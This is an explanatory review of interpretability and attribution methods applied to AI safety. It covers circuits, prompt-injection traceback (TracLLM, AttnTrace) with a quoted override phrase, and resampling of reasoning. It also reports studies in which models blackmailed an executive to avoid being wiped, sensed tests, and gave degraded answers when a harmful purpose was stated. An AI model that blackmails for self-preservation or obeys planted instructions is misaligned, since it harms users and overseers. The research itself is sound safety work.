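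A second difficulty is that a circuit can leave much of the model's behavior unexplained. The Mary-and-John circuit retains 87% of the logit difference, but it describes only attention heads, and the model fails at the task if all the feed-forward networks after the first layer are disabled. Wang and colleagues also tested the circuit and the full model with the same heads removed from both. The two responded alike when the heads were chosen at random, but a deliberate search found sets of heads for which the gap between them reached 87% of the original logit difference. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model's performance, so high faithfulness doesn't show that a circuit is complete. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) later found considerable detail that earlier studies of the same circuit had missed, including features that heads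 use to communicate.

An incomplete circuit can still correctly predict how a model will behave. Wang and colleagues' circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, so they expected that repeating "Mary" as well would confuse the model. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23%, while adding one about John instead gave 0.4%. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit.

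More recent work suggests that the remainder may be large for ordinary text. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) searched for the subgraph of a given size that best reproduces a model's output. A small subgraph, mostly from the early layers, could reconstruct the probabilities of the most likely words but not the whole distribution. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of Anthropic's paper on attribution graphs, reports that the largest replacement model had the same top word as the original on only 50% of prompts. Error nodes can make up the difference in the graph for a single prompt without explaining it.

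Circuit analysis also takes a lot of work. Gradient methods and contextual decomposition have made it much faster to find candidate heads, but someone still has to work out what the heads do. Researchers now try to use AI agents for this, which makes overlap with a published circuit an even worse test, because an agent that has read about the circuit could score well without analysing the model. In an example from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 described the name movers, S-inhibition heads and induction heads of the Mary-and-John circuit from memory, though it credited the work to Anthropic instead of Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research and Berkeley. A fair test needs an unpublished circuit or new interventions whose results the agent has to predict.

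## What the two kinds of explanation can show about safety

Token attribution can help a safety investigation when a piece of text causes a model's behaviour, while circuit analysis and other ways of reading the model's internal states can help when no particular piece of text is responsible.

The Dutch groups claim less than this for their methods. They presented value zeroing as a measure of context mixing, PECoRe as a way to study how translation models use context, and MIRAGE as a source of citations that readers can check. Most of the evidence on safety therefore comes from other work.

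### Protected attributes

The simplest way to find out whether a job applicant's gender or ethnicity affected a model's decision is to change the name and run the model again. This is blank-out with a better baseline, because replacing the name leaves an ordinary application instead of one with a gap.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied such changes in Qwen3-8B, a small model that writes out its reasoning. The prompt described a mid-level IT job and asked whether to interview the candidate. The résumé stayed the same while the name changed to suggest a Black or White man or woman. They selected eight résumés on which the model's answers varied (46% "yes" on average) and generated 500 responses for each name.

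Reasoning in such tests almost never mentions gender or ethnicity, so they looked at which other remarks changed with the name. They grouped similar sentences and measured how much each group raised or lowered the chance of a "yes". Calling the candidate overqualified lowered it, and mentioning skills unrelated to the job, such as speaking Spanish, often did too. Sentences that were more common for Black women than for White men tended to raise the chance of an interview, though the correlation was only 0.25.

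In a regression, the sentences accounted for 77.5% of the difference between these two groups of candidates on average. The result was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés. But a regression shows only that the sentences and the decisions varied together. The researchers had also picked résumés on which the model was undecided.

A token score for the name would add little to this experiment. It could help an auditor choose which of thousands of applications to test, but someone would still have to swap the names.

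Internal methods can detect attributes that the model has inferred, which swapping words cannot do. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translated Claude models' activations into English, and the descriptions included users' gender and occupation where the context revealed them. This shows that the information is present in the model, but showing that it affected a decision would require an intervention.

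### Planted instructions

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in a document that a model will read. Context traceback starts from the resulting bad output and searches for the passages that caused it. Two methods from Pennsylvania State University do this. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) removes passages and measures the effect, while *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses attention weights.

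TracLLM saves time by scoring groups of passages. To pick five passages out of 200, it starts with eight groups of 25 and estimates each group's Shapley value. It keeps the best five groups, halves them and repeats until each group contains one passage. This takes six rounds, with at most ten groups in each. TracLLM also averages only the largest effects observed for each group, because a passage that matters only in combination with another has no effect in many of the orders in which groups can be added.

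AttnTrace averages the attention that the output gives to the five most-attended tokens in each passage. These are often full stops, which its developers suspect collect information from the sentence before them. AttnTrace repeats this 30 times, each time on a random 40% of the passages, because passages that call for the same output split the model's attention, and leaving some out makes the others easier to detect.

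The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B. In one, the researchers took documents averaging about 11,000 words and inserted, at five random places, an instruction to give a wrong answer. In the other, they added five misleading texts per question to a database from which the model received 50 texts. Each method selected five passages, and the table shows the share that were malicious.

| Method | Planted instructions | Seconds | Misleading texts | Seconds |
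|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.06 | 8.8 | 0.33 | 1.6 |
| Removing one passage at a time | 0.17 | 192.1 | 0.27 | 27.1 |
| Asking the model to cite | 0.22 | 2.2 | 0.68 | 0.9 |
| Shapley value, sampled | 0.68 | 455.9 | 0.75 | 145.5 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 410.7 | 0.74 | 170.2 |
| Average attention | 0.77 | 2.1 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 2.6 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| Each passage on its own | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.77 | 2.1 |
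| TracLLM | 0.94 | 403.7 | 0.80 | 135.3 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 21.7 | 0.95 | 8.1 |

When the context contains five copies of a passage that leads the model to a wrong answer, removing one passage at a time fails because the other four copies still produce that answer. Giving the model each passage on its own avoids this problem, and this method found planted instructions as well as TracLLM did in about a hundredth of the time. However, it can't be relied on to find passages that work only in combination. When the attack needed two such passages, TracLLM and AttnTrace both found 98% of the planted instructions.

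Gradients did worst on planted instructions, but the comparison did not include PECoRe or MIRAGE, so this result doesn't necessarily count against them. The test added up gradient lengths over whole passages and explained the whole output, whereas PECoRe and MIRAGE look for the individual words that influenced individual context-sensitive tokens.

The best evidence for traceback comes from removing the passages it finds. With three copies of the instruction, the attack's success rate on Llama fell from 77% to 1% after Wang and colleagues deleted the five passages that AttnTrace ranked highest. On GPT-5 it fell from 60% to 0%, even though they used Llama's attention weights because OpenAI does not expose GPT-5's. An investigator can run this check without knowing whether attention weights are faithful in general.

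AttnTrace was also tested on an 18,350-word research paper containing a hidden instruction to write a positive review. GPT-4o mini strongly recommended acceptance. AttnTrace took 36 seconds and gave its highest score to the passage containing the instruction. A search for "ignore all previous instructions" would also have found this instruction, but a keyword search could miss a less conventional one.

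### Stated reasoning

Deleting or changing a sentence in a model's written reasoning is a better guide to whether that sentence mattered than reading the reasoning as a record of how the model reached its answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this for 20 solutions to maths problems, averaging 144 sentences each, by a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. For each sentence, they had the model continue the solution 100 times with the sentence and 100 times without it. From the continuations without it, they kept those where the model's replacement sentence had a different meaning. A sentence's importance is the KL divergence of the answers after a different sentence from the answers after the original. If answers are counted only as right or wrong, a sentence has an importance of 0.38 when the model is right 80% of the time with it and 40% with a different one.

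Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had the most influence, more than those that carried out calculations. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was heading for 20, four for each digit, until it proposed in its thirteenth sentence to convert the number to decimal first. Its chance of reaching the right answer, 19, then rose sharply. Making the model answer immediately after that sentence, as earlier studies did, would hide the sentence's importance because the model had not yet done the calculation.

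Two attention-based methods need less computation than resampling. One finds heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, and the other blocks all attention to a sentence and measures the change in later ones. Their average correlations with the resampling results were 0.22 and 0.20, respectively. Bogdan and colleagues consider the second correlation substantial, given that blocking attention and resampling measure partly different things. Even so, both correlations are too weak for the attention-based methods to replace resampling for an individual sentence.

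*Thought Branches* applies resampling to a scenario in which an AI system reads company emails and learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail. Macar and colleagues collected 20 such responses from each of four reasoning models and resampled each sentence 100 times. Models often repeat a removed idea, so the researchers kept resampling until it no longer came back.

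Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after one to four attempts, and their importance was about 0.001 to 0.003, lower than that of sentences that planned the blackmail. An importance of 0.002 corresponds to a shift of about 3 percentage points in a choice between two equally likely outcomes.

Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival are mostly rationalisations, though they don't claim to have ruled out self-preservation as a motive. They are right to be cautious, because the emails about the wipe remained in the prompt. If those emails were enough to motivate the model, deleting a sentence that restates the motive would change little. Rewriting the emails so that nobody plans to wipe the system would test for that motive more directly.

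They also found that handwritten sentences discouraging blackmail had little effect when inserted into the reasoning, while similar sentences the model had generated itself at that point sometimes eliminated the blackmail. As with token baselines, an unnatural replacement can make the reasoning look less influential than it is.

Reasoning can influence an answer and still leave out an important cause. In another experiment, a prompt mentioned that a professor favoured a wrong answer. For 40 questions where this hint led the model to that answer, Macar and colleagues copied increasing amounts of reasoning that never mentioned the professor into a prompt without the hint. The chance of the wrong answer usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. Someone checking the reasoning for a lie might therefore find nothing to flag.

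### Hidden aims

Token attribution is least useful for finding hidden aims, because an aim that a model learned in training may not correspond to any word in the prompt. AI labs mostly look for such aims in the model's internal states.

The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues pair a model that describes an activation in words with one that tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. They are trained to reconstruct activations accurately, and after training they recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. Researchers can also intervene on a model by editing a description. In a test on a rhyming couplet, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description and steering Claude Opus 4.6 accordingly changed the rhyme about half the time.

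Anthropic used the method in its audit of Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed, without saying so, that it was being tested. Nobody can check this belief directly, so the researchers tested whether descriptions of it varied as expected. These descriptions appeared more often in test transcripts than in real use, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic. This supports using the method to measure suspicion across many transcripts, but a single description is weaker evidence because it can include invented details.

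They also had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model from an earlier study. Agents with access to the descriptions found the cause more often than agents using other tools, and could do so without seeing the training data. Other internal methods have had similar uses. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* tests models that answer questions about another model's activations, including about misalignment introduced by fine-tuning. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that individual neurons helped an auditor uncover hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, though classifiers trained on labelled examples were usually better at detecting harmful text.

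These methods show what a model represents. Circuit analysis can also explain how the model produces a suspicious behaviour. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) gives preliminary results for Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 questions with two possible answers. The model answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the user stated a harmful purpose.

Token attribution could identify the announcement as the cause but could not show whether the model was deliberately choosing wrong answers. The researchers found that features for detecting harm interacted with a refusal feature to turn attention away from the correct option. Suppressing the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93%. The accuracy under pressure also fits this account, because deliberate sabotage on every question would give a score near 0%, whereas a model that had lost track of the right option would score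 about 50%.

### Problems nobody suspected

All of these investigations began with a question. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied users who don't know what to look for. They trained models to rely on artefacts planted in the data and tested three kinds of explanation: attribution to parts of the input, scores for human-chosen concepts, and lists of influential training examples. None worked well when the user didn't know about the artefact, especially if it was hard to see, like a blurred background. Attribution also sometimes indicated that a model relied on an artefact when it didn't.

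In text, an unusual word is easy to notice in a list of high scores. The equivalent of a blurred background would be something like length or writing style, which is harder to notice because it is spread over every token. Circuit analysis, which the study did not include, has a related weakness. Activation patching needs a corrupted prompt, and a researcher who doesn't suspect a problem won't know what to corrupt.

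*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the artefact is unknown, and concludes, more optimistically, that some may be effective.

Newer methods have had some success at finding unexpected causes. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it was strongly representing the user as a native Russian speaker. The model still answered one such prompt in Russian after researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", so the word "vodka" was not needed to trigger the switch. Following up on the descriptions, the researchers found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. Examining the activations therefore helped them find a cause that the words of the prompt would not have revealed, although they already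 knew that the model was switching languages.

Attribution can also help search for planted instructions when no bad output is known. In one AttnTrace test, DataSentinel, a detector of planted instructions, raised a false alarm on every long document. When it examined only the three passages that AttnTrace ranked highest, the false alarm rate fell to 6%, but it then missed up to 21% of attacks, depending on the type of attack.

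For large-scale searches, developers still rely heavily on reading what models write. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The scan found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

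### How laboratories rate interpretability

Two leading laboratories have turned away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind announced that their team would work directly on safety problems and judge progress by experiments. Their motivating example was Anthropic's work on steering Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activations to make it less aware of being tested.

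Anthropic's team has made a similar change and now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, resampling sentences will reveal less, and methods that inspect activations will matter more.

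Lindsey also expects more investigations into why models misbehave, which often depend on knowing what a model was "thinking" or which parts of the context drove its decision. Token attribution is well suited to identifying those parts of the context, since an investigator can remove the suspected text and run the model again.

Priorities changed partly because the older methods are hard to use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* says that trained researchers still have to carefully interpret attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder outputs.

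Some researchers remain optimistic about understanding whole networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, but calls this a working hypothesis. The Information reports in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.
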